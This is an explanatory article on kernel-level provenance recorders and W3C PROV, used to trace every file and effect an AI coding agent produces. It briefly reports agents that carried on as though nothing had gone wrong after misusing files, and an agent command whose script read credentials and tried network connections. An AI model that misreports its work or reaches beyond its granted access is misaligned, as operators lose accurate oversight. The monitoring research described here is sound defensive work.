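# Whole-system provenance graphs and the W3C PROV model for tracing what AI agents change

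## Provenance graphs and what an AI agent does to a computer

A provenance graph is a record of where the data on a computer came from and where it went. Its nodes are the machine's running programs, files and network connections. Its edges are timestamped operations that moved data or control between nodes, such as a program reading a file, starting another program or sending bytes to a server. An investigator can pick any file and search backward for its origins, or pick a program and search forward for its effects.

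Operating-system researchers have built recorders for provenance graphs since PASS in 2006; CamFlow is a later example. Security analysts use the graphs to reconstruct break-ins. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published PROV, a general model for describing provenance of any kind. Since 2025 several groups have applied both the graphs and PROV to AI agents, meaning language models that work on a computer in a loop, reading files, running commands and changing things. (PROV also has a type called Agent, but it means whoever bears responsibility.) Once an AI agent has finished, an operator wants to find every artifact it produced or modified. An artifact is usually a file, but it can also be a commit in a repository on somebody else's server.

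### Processes, files and events

A process is a running program with its own memory. It can reach the disk and the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making requests called system calls. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Opening a file, reading it, starting another process and sending data through a socket (a process's end of a network connection) all take system calls. The kernel is therefore an attractive place to record what a program does, because the program's reads and writes mostly go through this interface whether or not the programmer thought about logging.

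Whole-system provenance is provenance that the kernel captures for all processes on a machine, without requiring support from the programs themselves. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) defines such a record as covering everything from system start to shutdown.

*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, defines an event, the basic unit of the record, as a subject, an operation and an object, plus the time. The subject is the process that acts, and the object is whatever it acts on. Each event becomes an edge in the graph, pointing in the direction the data flows. When a process writes a file, the edge points from the process to the file, and when it reads the file, the edge points from the file to the process, even though the process is still the subject.

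Edges form a chain only when their timing allows it. *Enabling Efficient Attack Investigation via Human-in-the-Loop Security Analysis* (2022) gives the usual condition. A later event e₂, from node u₂ to node v₂, can depend on an earlier event e₁, from u₁ to v₁, if v₁ = u₂ and e₁ started before e₂ ended. The condition compares a start with an end because operations take time, and one may still pass data to another while they overlap.

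A backward trace applies this test repeatedly. It starts from one event, collects every event that could have fed it, then every event that could have fed those, and stops when it finds nothing new. A forward trace does the same in the other direction. In *Backtracking Intrusions*, King and Chen ran backward traces from suspicious files on honeypots, computers they had set up for attackers to break into, and the traces led back to the attackers' entry points. A backward trace returns the files and processes that *could* have affected the starting point, since an edge shows only that data had a path.

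### The AI agent and its harness

A language model only turns text into text. The program around it, called the harness, sends the prompts, runs the tool calls and keeps the session's state. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The whole prompt, including earlier messages and tool results, has to fit into the model's context window.

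A session is one run of an AI agent. A turn is one model call and the tool calls it requests, though Bolin uses the word for the whole exchange from the user's message to the final answer, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.

The kind of tool an agent uses matters for tracing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) separates a harness's built-in tools, which read, write or search files, from its shell tool, which can run any command. The harness implements the built-in tools itself, so it has the name of each file they touch. For a shell command, it has the command string and the printed output.

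### A session and its graph

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to clean a dataset and publish the result. The harness is process P0. Writing W for a web page and R for a remote repository, the events are these, in order of time, with the direction of each edge in brackets:

1. P0 reads README.md (README.md → P0)
2. P0 reads data.csv (data.csv → P0)
3. P0 fetches W (W → P0)
4. P0 writes clean.py (P0 → clean.py)
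5. P0 starts P1, a Python process (P0 → P1)
6. P1 reads clean.py (clean.py → P1)
7. P1 reads data.csv (data.csv → P1)
8. P1 writes summary.csv (P1 → summary.csv)
9. P0 edits config.yaml (P0 → config.yaml)
10. P0 pushes to R (P0 → R)
11. That night P9, a scheduled job that the AI agent did not start, reads config.yaml (config.yaml → P9)
12. P9 writes report.html (P9 → report.html)

A real session would also include a shell between P0 and P1, a separate process for git, and hundreds of library files that Python would open before clean.py. The twelve events are enough to illustrate the two questions an operator is likely to ask.

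*Where did summary.csv come from?* The backward trace starts at event 8 and reaches P1. P1's inputs were clean.py, data.csv and P0, which started it. P0 also wrote clean.py, and before that it had read README.md, data.csv and W. So the answer has six nodes: P1, P0, clean.py, data.csv, README.md and W. The trace depends on when events happened. If P0 had fetched W only after event 5, the page would have come too late to affect the script or the launch of P1, and the trace would leave it out.

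The forward trace from P0 shows what the session affected, known as its blast radius. It reaches clean.py, P1, summary.csv, config.yaml and R, then continues through config.yaml to P9 and report.html. P9 belongs to the system's scheduler rather than to the process tree (P0 and its descendants), so an operator who followed only child processes would miss report.html.

### What the harness's log leaves out

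Harnesses keep logs, which are often detailed. For this session, the log would hold the user's request, the model's messages, the full text of clean.py, the command that ran it, the command's output, the edit to config.yaml and the push. For P1, it would record "run clean.py" but not the files P1 opened. It would have no entry for P9, which ran after the session ended.

The log contains the source of clean.py, and in a case this small, reading it is enough to find out which files the script opens. It isn't enough when the script takes its file names from a setting, or when the command runs something that was already in the project. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which removes build products in one project and deletes the source code and its history in another, because the instructions are in a Makefile. They also ran AI agents'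 commands under a system-call tracer. One command, "python3 scripts/check-deps.py", has a name that suggests a routine check of dependencies. It involved three processes and yielded 353 facts about files, in a raw trace of 165 KB. The script had read a credentials file and tried to open network connections, which the sandbox stopped.

Asking an AI agent afterward what it did is a poor substitute for a record. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 68% of the incidents and demonstrated exploits where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. People post such reports when something has broken, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. It does show that an agent's own account is unreliable in the cases where an operator most needs one.

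Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the checkpoints for rewinding a session cover edits made with its file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *K-Dense BYOK* that most scientific outputs come from running a script, so their research assistant compares the working folder before and after each command and links any changed file to that command. If the change might belong to a neighbouring step, the program labels the link "inferred" instead of "observed". The comparison would catch summary.csv but not event 7, because reading data.csv leaves it unchanged. It would also miss anything P1 writes outside the folder.

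P9 is harder still. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same situation in *Agent-Warden*. A script launched by an AI agent wrote a temporary file, and a second process renamed it. Later, a monitoring script unrelated to the agent started a process that read the file. Langfuse, a platform that collects traces from instrumented applications, recorded the agent's side but did not link it to the later read. Agent-Warden, which records process and file events in the kernel, recovered the whole chain in all 30 runs in each of four configurations. The team wrote the workload and knew what graph to expect. The test shows that the link can be recovered, but it does not measure how much of an ordinary session such a recorder would catch.

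Delayed effects are common in practice, at least on one developer's workstation. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions with 20,577 tool executions and found 292 cases in which one session read a file that a different session had last written. The median gap between the write and the read was 8.8 days, and only 4.5% of the reads came within ten minutes. These readers were other sessions rather than scheduled jobs. The analysis used session transcripts, so it would have missed a reader like P9.

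### Conditions for tracing every artifact

To answer both questions for any session, a provenance system must capture every event, record precise edges, link each event to the model call behind it, store the data affordably, and trace effects beyond the machine.

A trace can only follow recorded edges. If event 11 is lost, report.html drops out of the blast radius, with no sign that anything is missing. Recording also has to begin early enough. If it started with the session, the backward trace from summary.csv ends at data.csv and cannot show who put that file there. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026), a survey of methods for finding where something began to spread, warns that an incident may have started before log collection began.

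Too many edges are also a problem. P0 had read README.md, data.csv and W before it edited config.yaml, so in the graph all three are ancestors of config.yaml and, through P9, of report.html. If only README.md influenced the edit, the paths from the other two are false dependencies, meaning they imply an influence that did not occur. A person can check three inputs by hand, but this is impractical on a busy machine. In one attack that *SPARSE* (2024) analyses, the backward trace had about 200,000 edges, of which about 22 were critical. This growth is known as dependency explosion.

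Kernel events include process numbers, paths and times, but not prompts. A call to a model on a provider's server normally reaches the kernel as encrypted traffic on a socket, and nothing in the event for config.yaml identifies the turn that requested the edit. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a monitor inside the application records a successful "execute script" call and a system monitor records a shell process writing to a file, but neither has enough information to connect the two. Even when the connection is correct, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A graph may therefore show that W fed into the edit without showing whether W was a good reason for it.

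Because of these delays, events have to be stored until someone needs them. An operator who wants to explain report.html needs the events of the day before and, going by the figures from Khan and Kumar K S, would often need those of the previous week or month. Wu and colleagues found that a typical command produces tens of kilobytes of raw trace. That counts only the AI agent's own commands, whereas whole-system provenance covers every process on the machine, all day, including the many unrelated to any session.

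The graph of a single machine can't trace the effects of event 10 past R, although colleagues may pull the new config.yaml within minutes and a build server may act on it. The graph also lacks the history of the server that W came from, and *Source Detection in Complex Networks* notes that an event on another machine may have triggered the process that looks like the origin on this one. The harness's own tools don't fill these gaps either, because file checkpointing in the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building AI agents, covers only local files.

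## How operating systems record provenance

A recorder can add an edge to the graph only if its code runs when the data moves. Most designs put that code in the kernel. They differ mainly in where the code sits and how much of the kernel has to change to accommodate it.

### From a write to an edge

Event 9 of the example, the edit to config.yaml, ends with P0 making a *write* system call. P0 passes the kernel the bytes to write and a file descriptor, a small number it received when it opened the file. The descriptor is valid only within P0, so the kernel looks up the file it refers to. Linux represents every file by an inode, a structure that holds the file's metadata and stays the same when somebody renames the file.

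Before the bytes move, the kernel checks whether P0 may write to that inode. Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a Linux framework for adding checks of this kind. It runs a module's code at points called hooks, just before each access to a file, a socket or another kernel object. Kernel developers built these hooks for access control, and SELinux is a well-known module that uses them. A module can also use them only to record accesses, and *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) describes a recorder built this way.

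When P0 writes, the hook gives Hi-Fi the actor, the open file and the direction of the access. Hi-Fi must then identify the actor and the file in a way that will match in later events. For the actor, it numbers the kernel's credential structures, which record the rights under which a process or the kernel is acting. Process numbers wouldn't be enough because the kernel sometimes acts without a request from any process. For the file, Hi-Fi combines the inode number with a unique identifier for the file system. This pair stays valid as long as the file exists, even on a USB drive that moves between machines.

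Hi-Fi writes a record of the action, with its subject, object and context, into a ring buffer in kernel memory. A collector, an ordinary process running outside the kernel (in user space), reads this buffer as if it were a file and processes the records however the operator wants. To build a graph, it finds or creates nodes for P0 and config.yaml and adds the edge P0 → config.yaml.

The collector is a process that reads a file, so its reads fire the same hook. In early prototypes, Pohly and colleagues found that an idle machine produced an endless stream of records, all describing the collector reading its own records. They fixed this by marking the collector as "opaque", so Hi-Fi records its activity only when it makes a significant change to the file system.

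### Why nodes need versions

The example lists event 9 as a single write, but an edit usually starts with a read. P0 reads the old text of config.yaml and then writes the new text. With one node per file, this gives two edges, config.yaml → P0 and P0 → config.yaml, which form a cycle and make the file its own ancestor. The graph also cannot distinguish the settings P0 found from the settings P9 used that night.

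The fix is to give the file a new node whenever its content changes:

config.yaml:0 → P0 → config.yaml:1 → P9

The number after the colon is the version. A backward trace from report.html now reaches the edited file, then P0, then the file as it was before the session, where it stops. Hi-Fi originally didn't version files. In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, Bates, Tian and colleagues added a counter that goes up with each write, because without it an investigator couldn't be sure what a file had contained when a process read it. The collector couldn't work this out afterward, since kernel events race with one another.

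Processes also change as they take in data. CamFlow, described in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017), creates a new version of a process or other object each time data flows into it. In the example, P0 becomes P0:1 when it reads README.md, P0:2 when it reads data.csv and P0:3 when it fetches W. P0:3 writes clean.py. Reading the old config.yaml then produces P0:4, which writes the new one. Edges also join each version to the next, because a process keeps what it has in memory. If P0 had fetched W after writing clean.py, W would feed a later version of P0, and no path would lead from W to the script. Versions therefore replace the timestamp comparisons used in the earlier trace.

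However, creating a version for each write can add too many nodes to the graph, because a program may write one large file in thousands of small pieces. In *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006) therefore grouped writes together in PASS and normally started a new version only when the last process closed the file. This delay made cycles possible again. If one process reads file a and writes file b while another reads b and writes a, each process is an ancestor of the other until the files close.

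PASS checked for such loops before adding a record. When it found one, it merged the processes involved into a single node with all of their inputs. This kept the graph free of cycles but lost the record of which process had read what. The cycle-breaking code was also the largest source of errors in the system.

Operators can currently configure CamFlow to create a new version at every change of state or only where a cycle would otherwise appear. Avoiding cycles is a weaker guarantee than preserving order. The path W → P0 → clean.py contains no cycle even if P0 fetched W too late to affect the script. A recorder that splits nodes only to prevent cycles could therefore leave P0 as one node, and tracing would again require comparing times.

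### PASS: provenance as part of storage

The Harvard group that built PASS regarded provenance as metadata, like a file's size or owner, and concluded that the storage system should maintain it. They modified Linux 2.4.29 to intercept system calls and added a file system, PASTA, that sat on top of an ordinary one and kept provenance in a database inside the kernel.

When the shell ran "sort a > b", PASS attached the command line, the environment variables, the kernel version and the list of loaded kernel modules to the new *sort* process. When *sort* read a, PASS gave the process a reference to that file. When *sort* wrote b, PASS gave b a reference to the process, and through it to everything the process had read. PASS dropped exact duplicates, so a thousand reads of the same file left one record. Finally, it wrote b's ancestry to a database.

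Early users liked being able to turn this record into a script that would recreate a file they had arrived at by trial and error. The record also unexpectedly listed /bin/mount, the program that attaches disks, as an ancestor of files that *sort* had produced. This happened because the Linux C library often reads a table of mounted disks, which *mount* had written. The dependency was real, but of little use to somebody asking where their sorted list came from.

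The prototype did not follow data across the network, so in the example it would have missed the web page W. Building the Linux kernel took 2,461 seconds with PASS and 2,227 without, an overhead of 10.5%. (Bates and colleagues later quoted 15.6%, but the 2006 paper gives 10.5%.) The overhead was much higher for small files. In a benchmark with 2,500 files of 4 KB each, creating the files took 3.02 seconds with PASS and 0.91 without.

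PASS ended because it was too hard to maintain. Some of its developers went on to build CamFlow, and they write that PASS was unmaintainable "almost from day one". Its last available source code modified 87 existing kernel files. The second version took more than two years to produce, and about a third of the effort went into moving to a newer kernel.

### SPADE: collecting from existing audit sources

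*SPADE* (Gehani and Tariq, 2012) avoids the maintenance problem by not modifying the kernel. It separates collecting provenance from storing and querying it. Small modules called reporters translate whatever the operating system already logs into nodes and edges. A central process buffers these, passes them through filters and stores them.

SPADE's main reporter on Linux uses the kernel's audit system, which vendors added so they could sell to US government agencies that required certified systems. An audit record of a read or write identifies the file only by its descriptor, so SPADE has to track which file each process opened under each descriptor. Because logging every read and write would noticeably slow the machine, Gehani and Tariq left those calls out and inferred the direction of flow from how a process opened the file. When P1 opens data.csv for reading, SPADE adds the edge data.csv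 → P1, even if P1 never reads from the file. If P0 keeps config.yaml open for both reading and writing, SPADE doesn't record the order of its reads and writes.

SPADE gets some process details from /proc, a directory where Linux publishes information about running processes, but a short-lived process may exit before SPADE reads its entry. A separate reporter polls for open network connections and is likely to miss brief ones. To record actual reads and writes, operators can use a different reporter that intercepts file operations in one chosen directory. This suits work confined to a project folder, but it records nothing about processes that never access that folder. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* cites the 2012 work as evidence that audit frameworks of this kind do not capture all the activity a security analysis needs.

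One SPADE filter replaces an uninterrupted run of reads or writes with a single edge that records the run's start and end. Another merges records of the same process from two reporters. A third connects a function inside a program to the operating-system process in which it ran. The operator can store the graph in the graph database Neo4j or in an SQL database, or write it to a file for drawing.

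SPADE's first version paused a program while recording each event. The redesigned version queues events so the program can continue, but loses some when they arrive faster than it can process them. On Linux, the overhead was under 5% for building the Apache web server and 12% for serving requests with it. On Windows, the overhead for the same build was 53%.

### Hi-Fi and Linux Provenance Modules: recording at the security hooks

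Pohly and colleagues argued against recording at system calls, because the kernel does not use them for its own actions. For example, if P0 ran clean.py directly as a program, the kernel itself would read the script's first line and start Python. A recorder limited to system calls would capture the request to run clean.py but not the kernel starting Python. The LSM hooks are placed around the objects themselves, so they fire whether a program or the kernel is acting.

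Hi-Fi records provenance from early in the boot process until shutdown. The ring buffer depends on the file-system code, which starts later than the security code, so Hi-Fi first keeps its records in a temporary buffer, for which one kilobyte was enough. A utility walks through the disk and writes a creation record for each file that existed before recording began. For example, data.csv would then have a node with a name and attributes, but still no history.

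Memory mapping is harder to record. Once the kernel makes a file appear as part of a process's memory, the process can read and write the file without any further request that a hook could catch. Hi-Fi records the mapping and its access mode, and assumes that data flowed whenever it could have. CamFlow makes a similar assumption for shared memory. Whenever data enters or leaves a process that shares memory, CamFlow also adds a flow to or from the shared area. Both systems record some false edges to avoid missing real ones.

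Hi-Fi added 6.2% to the time of a read, the largest increase for any system call that Pohly and colleagues measured. A kernel build took 110 seconds instead of 107, an increase of 2.8%, and PostMark, a benchmark that imitates a mail server's many small files, ran at the same speed. Hi-Fi took the place of a security module, and Bates and colleagues point out that an administrator therefore could not run SELinux beside it without a third-party patch.

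In 2015, Bates and colleagues introduced Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), which adds more than 170 provenance hooks to the kernel, each placed directly after the matching security hook. When a process opens a file, the kernel finds the inode, checks for errors, checks the ordinary permissions, runs the security hook and only then runs the provenance hook. The graph therefore contains only operations that the kernel allowed. If LPM cannot produce a record, it blocks the operation. The team argues that LPM inherits the completeness that others had verified for the security hooks.

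Provmon is a port of Hi-Fi to the new LPM hooks. The LPM paper advertises an overhead of 2.7% for Provmon, which is the lowest of its three results and comes from a kernel build that took 614 seconds instead of 598. The overhead was 4.8% for BLAST, a program that compares genetic sequences, and 7.5% for PostMark. LPM was also hard to maintain because it modified 74 existing kernel files. According to Pasquier and colleagues, nobody had ported it to a newer kernel by 2017.

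### CamFlow: a maintainable module with selective capture

CamFlow returns to the existing LSM hooks and adds one from NetFilter, the kernel's packet-filtering framework, for outgoing network traffic. It runs after all other security modules, so it also leaves out flows that another module has blocked. The 2017 version modified nine existing kernel files. In the ten weeks that Pasquier and colleagues examined, the largest port, from Linux 4.4 to 4.9, required changes to 17 lines of CamFlow's own code.

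An operator can set CamFlow to record the whole machine or only part of it. In selective mode, CamFlow can track a particular program, file, user, network address or control group (a set of processes that Linux manages together). It can also spread tracking to anything that receives data from a tracked object. For an AI agent, an operator might put the harness in its own control group and turn on spreading. CamFlow would record P0's writes and follow P1 to summary.csv. That night it would also record P9, because P9 reads the tracked config.yaml. It would not record unrelated processes.

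Such a setup works well for the forward trace, but the backward trace would again stop at data.csv, because the process that created that file had received nothing from the session. Pasquier and colleagues warn that spreading suits questions about where data has gone, but not necessarily questions about where it came from.

CamFlow writes its output in PROV-JSON, a text format for the W3C's PROV model, so other tools can read the graph without having to interpret Linux's internal structures. In whole-system mode, its overhead was 2% for a kernel build and 11% for the PostMark benchmark. Server programs slowed down more. Apache handled 12% fewer requests per second, and Redis, an in-memory database, handled 22% fewer on its worst-affected operation. Selective capture cut the PostMark overhead to 6%.

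According to its website, CamFlow is an actively maintained academic project with limited resources, is tested mostly in virtual machines, and offers packages only for Fedora Linux. Users have to boot a special kernel, which they either install from a package or build themselves.

### eBPF: loading the recorder into a running kernel

eBPF removes the special kernel. It is a Linux facility that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to hooks. The kernel verifies each program before running it, and rejects those that might access memory they shouldn't or fail to finish. A provenance collector attaches its programs to the relevant hooks, and each one copies the subject, object and time into a buffer that a process in user space reads. From there, the path to an edge is the same as in Hi-Fi.

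*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares ways to capture events and rates eBPF the most promising, as the only one that fully meets its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety. How well an eBPF collector works across kernel versions depends on where its programs attach. Tracepoints are markers that kernel developers place in the code, and they tend to remain from one release to the next. Kprobes can attach to almost any kernel function, but developers may rename or remove that function in the next release. eBPF programs can also attach to the LSM hooks, which lets them observe events from the same points as Hi-Fi and CamFlow without a kernel patch.

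The study measures the extra processor time for these kinds of hook, with every program recording the same fields. Its workloads are 50,000 web requests, 50,000 file writes of 512 KB each, and 50,000 launches of *echo*, a tiny program that prints its arguments. The *echo* workload resembles a coding agent running one short shell command after another.

A small example from 2026 is linprov, which tags every file written by a process that has used the network. It logs any attempt to execute a tagged file and can block it. It needs Linux 6.5 or later with eBPF enabled for the LSM hooks. A harness normally reaches its model over the network, so linprov would tag every file that P0 itself writes, including clean.py. But P1 executes Python, which only reads clean.py, so the rule about executing tagged files would not apply. Tags take fewer resources to keep than a graph, but they help only with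 the question they were designed for. AgentSight, the monitor for AI agents by Zheng and colleagues, also uses eBPF.

### The designs compared

| Design | Where it hooks | What it records | Kernel changes | Overhead and workload | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS (2006) | System calls and its own file system | Processes, files and pipes, with command lines and environment; no network data | 87 existing files modified | 10.5%, kernel build | Abandoned as unmaintainable |
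| SPADE (2012) | Linux audit system, /proc and other existing sources | Processes and file opens; reads and writes inferred; some connections | None | Under 5%, Apache build; 12%, Apache serving | Public repository; the newest paper it lists is from 2021 |
| Hi-Fi (2012) | LSM hooks | Processes, files, sockets, memory mappings and the kernel's own actions | Module built into the kernel, plus extra network hooks | 6.2%, single reads; 2.8%, kernel build | Continued as Provmon within LPM |
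| LPM (2015) | Its own hooks after the LSM hooks | As Hi-Fi, with file versions and remote addresses | 74 existing files modified | 2.7%, kernel build; 7.5%, PostMark | Not ported to newer kernels as of 2017 |
| CamFlow (2017) | LSM hooks and NetFilter | As LPM, with more attributes, process versions and selective capture | 9 existing files modified; special kernel | 2%, kernel build; 11%, PostMark; up to 22%, Redis | Described as active; Fedora packages |
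| eBPF collectors | Tracepoints, kprobes, function tracing or LSM hooks | Depends on the programs loaded | None, if the kernel has the needed eBPF features enabled | Depends on the collector | Depends on the collector |

The percentages are historical and can't be used to rank the systems. PASS ran on a 500 MHz Pentium III, LPM on a server with two quad-core processors, and CamFlow on a laptop chip. The later systems also record more about each event. Even the figures for single system calls are hard to compare. Hi-Fi added 6.2% to reads, about 0.9 microseconds on top of 13.7, but this was measured with *strace*, which itself slows every call it times. In a different benchmark, CamFlow added 56% to the simplest input and output calls, but that was 0.05 microseconds on top of 0.09.

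The kernel builds are a better guide for coding agents, which also spend much of their time starting compilers and other short-lived tools that read and write many small files. All three LSM-based designs added less than 3% overhead on that workload. The overhead of capturing events was therefore already modest by 2012, although these figures are little help in estimating the overhead of keeping the events for weeks.

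## Whether the record is complete

When a forward trace from a session doesn't reach a file, an operator can safely conclude that the session didn't change the file only if the graph has no missing edges.

Designers of provenance recorders take their standard of completeness from access control, where a reference monitor checks each attempt to use protected data. James Anderson's definition sets three conditions: the system must invoke the monitor on every access, the monitor must be tamperproof, and it must be small enough to verify. Bates and colleagues apply these conditions to recording by requiring a record with no gaps, a recorder that programs outside the kernel cannot disable or alter, and a way for people to check that the recorder works correctly. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* uses the term "provenance monitor" for a recorder that meets these conditions.

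The third condition is hard to meet on Linux. Any kernel module can write anywhere in kernel memory, so Bates and colleagues have to trust the whole kernel. They also did not formally verify LPM itself.

The first condition takes more than well-placed hooks. An edge such as P0 → config.yaml appears correctly in the graph only if four premises hold:

1. The write passes a hook.
2. The code at the hook records it correctly.
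3. The record survives until it reaches storage.
4. The record identifies P0 and config.yaml well enough to match them with other events.

Researchers have tested all four. The first holds for most operations in an ordinary session, while the third and fourth have failed on a large scale in widely used tools.

### Whether every flow passes a hook

LPM's claim to completeness is based on earlier proofs that the kernel runs an LSM security hook before every security-sensitive operation. Those operations include every access to files, network buffers, shared memory and the kernel's other controlled data types.

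The weakness of the earlier proofs is that they were about access control, which only has to stop programs from reaching data they have no right to. A provenance recorder has to capture every movement of data, including the permitted ones. *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) checked whether the LSM hooks meet this stricter requirement.

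Georget and colleagues examined one system call at a time. The GCC compiler turns the kernel's code for a call into a graph of instructions and jumps, and every execution follows a path through it from start to end. They marked the instructions that move data, traced backward from each, and discarded every path that passed through an LSM hook. Some of the remaining paths could never run, for example because they required a variable to both equal zero and exceed ten. A GCC plug-in collected the conditions along each path, and a solver tested whether any values could satisfy them all. If every remaining path is impossible, the hooks cover the call completely. Loops would create infinitely many paths, so the analysis follows only paths without repetition and discards earlier constraints on any variable that the loop changes.

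Of the 38 calls in the team's results, 31 passed, including the usual ones for reading and writing files and starting processes. Four had problem paths without a hook, and three had no hook at all. The team used heuristics to find the instructions that move data, and judged that the paths still open in three of the 31 passing calls were not real flows. It left memory-mapped files, shared memory and simultaneous calls for later work.

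According to *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance*, a small number of extra hooks is enough to close these gaps and intercept all flows between kernel objects. CamFlow's developers maintain a kernel patch that adds them. The version for Linux 5.1.7 (CamFlow, 2019) makes the changes Georget and colleagues had suggested, and some others. An eBPF collector on an unpatched kernel can use only the hooks that kernel already has. Information can also pass between programs without any hooked operation, so even a verified set of hooks gives a complete record only of the kinds of flow it was built to cover.

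### Whether the hook records the flow correctly

*ProvMark* (Chan, Cheney and colleagues, 2019) tests recorders from the outside. For each system call, it uses two almost identical programs, called the background and the foreground. For the call that closes a file, for instance, the background program only opens a file, while the foreground program opens and then closes it. ProvMark runs each program several times under the recorder and compares the runs to remove timestamps and identifiers that change every time. It then finds the background graph inside the foreground graph and subtracts it. What remains is the recorder's representation of that one call. If nothing remains, the recorder missed the call. Finding one graph inside another can take exponential time in the worst case, but a logic solver was sufficient for graphs this small.

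The team tested SPADE, CamFlow and OPUS, a recorder that intercepts calls to the C library. Of 44 system calls, SPADE recorded 30 in its default configuration, OPUS 31 and CamFlow 32. Some gaps are not recording failures. ProvMark could not measure a few calls, such as the one that ends a process, and others, such as duplicating a file descriptor, move no data. Which calls are missing matters more than the total. OPUS leaves out reads and writes by default, so its graph of the example session would lack most of the edges.

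Even when all three systems recorded a call, they often represented it differently. For a renamed file, SPADE creates one node for the old name and one for the new, OPUS creates about a dozen nodes, and CamFlow attaches a new path to the existing file. A query written for one system may therefore fail on another.

When a program started another through *vfork*, one of several calls for this purpose, SPADE showed the new process without an edge from its parent. The Linux audit system reports a call when it finishes, and *vfork* suspends the parent, so SPADE received reports of the child's activity before the report of its creation. If P0 had started P1 this way, a forward trace could still reach P1 through clean.py, but it would miss an AI agent's command that was started this way and used no file from the session.

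Chan and colleagues also found that SPADE's filter for merging runs of reads and writes had no effect in the version they tested, because the filter and the recorder used different names for the same property. The developers fixed this, but such faults are a good reason for operators to test their own configuration before relying on it. However, ProvMark handles only one call or a short sequence at a time, and only programs that behave identically on every run, so its results are weak evidence about a busy machine where many processes act at once.

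CamFlow's developers address the same question with tools that use the source code to derive a model of the graph each hook should produce. The developers check these models by hand. A full proof of correctness would need a complete formal model of Linux, which did not exist when Chan and colleagues wrote.

### Whether the record survives to storage

When a recorder produces events faster than its collector can process them, it has to drop records, slow the machine or stop the machine. LPM is designed to stop the machine when resources for recording run out, a consequence Bates and colleagues accept, while most other tools drop records.

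*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) measured how many events recorders lose. The team ran PostMark, a mail-server benchmark, on a two-core laptop processor and compared the logged file creations and deletions with the known number. CamFlow lost about 66% of them, and ProvBPF, a similar recorder for containers, lost about 98%. Both ran in a virtual machine, which may have made their results worse. CamFlow captured everything only when the team slowed PostMark down sixteenfold. The standard Linux audit daemon lost nothing, but it made PostMark about eight times slower. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that slow logging pipelines left most attack events unrecorded in audit systems designed to withstand attackers.

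These losses cast doubt on the low overheads reported for earlier recorders. When Sekar and colleagues timed PostMark at full speed, CamFlow's overhead roughly matched its published figure, but CamFlow was dropping most of the events.

Their own recorder, eAudit, uses eBPF programs at the entry and exit of 80 system calls, so its coverage depends on that list instead of on the LSM hooks. Most of its speed comes from how it moves records out of the kernel. On their 12-core machine, adding a record to the buffer shared by all cores took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the collector took about 2.9. Doing both for every event limits a recorder to a few hundred thousand events per second, while programs on several cores can make millions of calls.

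eAudit therefore gives each core a small private buffer. It moves records to the shared buffer in batches of about 100 and wakes the collector once every eight batches. The cost per event becomes

0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds,

down from 3.7. More urgent records, such as those of programs starting, go out sooner. The records are also small, at 17 bytes on average compared with 850 for the audit daemon.

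With this design, eAudit lost no events on any of seven benchmarks, including one that made about 17 million calls per second. Without the private buffers, it lost up to 60%. Programs took about 18% longer on average, or 5.8% longer excluding the three benchmarks built to make calls as fast as possible. Sekar and colleagues caution that machines with more than a dozen cores may need further changes.

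Buffering makes the second of Anderson's conditions harder to meet, because anyone who gains administrator (root) rights can reach records that are still in memory. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, found that eAudit's records could stay there for several seconds on a lightly loaded machine, contrary to what the eAudit paper had suggested. Their extension, WinSeal, sends records to a locked-down remote server within about 5 milliseconds on average, and can attach a cryptographic code to each so that an investigator can detect changes. eAudit and WinSeal together had an overhead of 9.5%, or 15% with the codes.

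WinSeal protects only what it recorded before an intruder became root, and the same limit would apply to an AI agent running as root. Mishra and Sekar also acknowledge that losing some records may be unavoidable at peak load. WinSeal numbers its records in sequence, so a gap in the numbers can at least reveal a loss.

### Whether the record identifies its objects

A record can be stored intact and still be useless if nobody can tell which file or process it refers to. In *Minding the Gap* (2026), Kimm, Mishra and Sekar looked for such records in a large public dataset from Transparent Computing, a program of DARPA, the US defence research agency. They examined the part derived from the Linux audit daemon, which was the most complete they had seen, and found 158,850 unknown files and 11,600 unknown processes.

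Many of these gaps occur because recording started too late. For example, if P0 had opened data.csv before recording started, the log would show P0 reading from descriptor 5 but not the earlier call that linked that descriptor to the file's path.

Pipes were a bigger problem. A pipe carries the output of one process to the input of another, as in the shell command "python clean.py | sort > summary.csv". More than 2.5 million pipes in the dataset had no recorded reads or writes, and another 87,313 had only one or the other. Pipes have no names, so the software that built the dataset identified them by their descriptors. Programs often duplicate and renumber descriptors, so the two ends of a pipe could appear as different objects. In the example above, a backward trace from summary.csv would then reach *sort* and the shell that started it, but not the Python process or any file that only Python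 had read.

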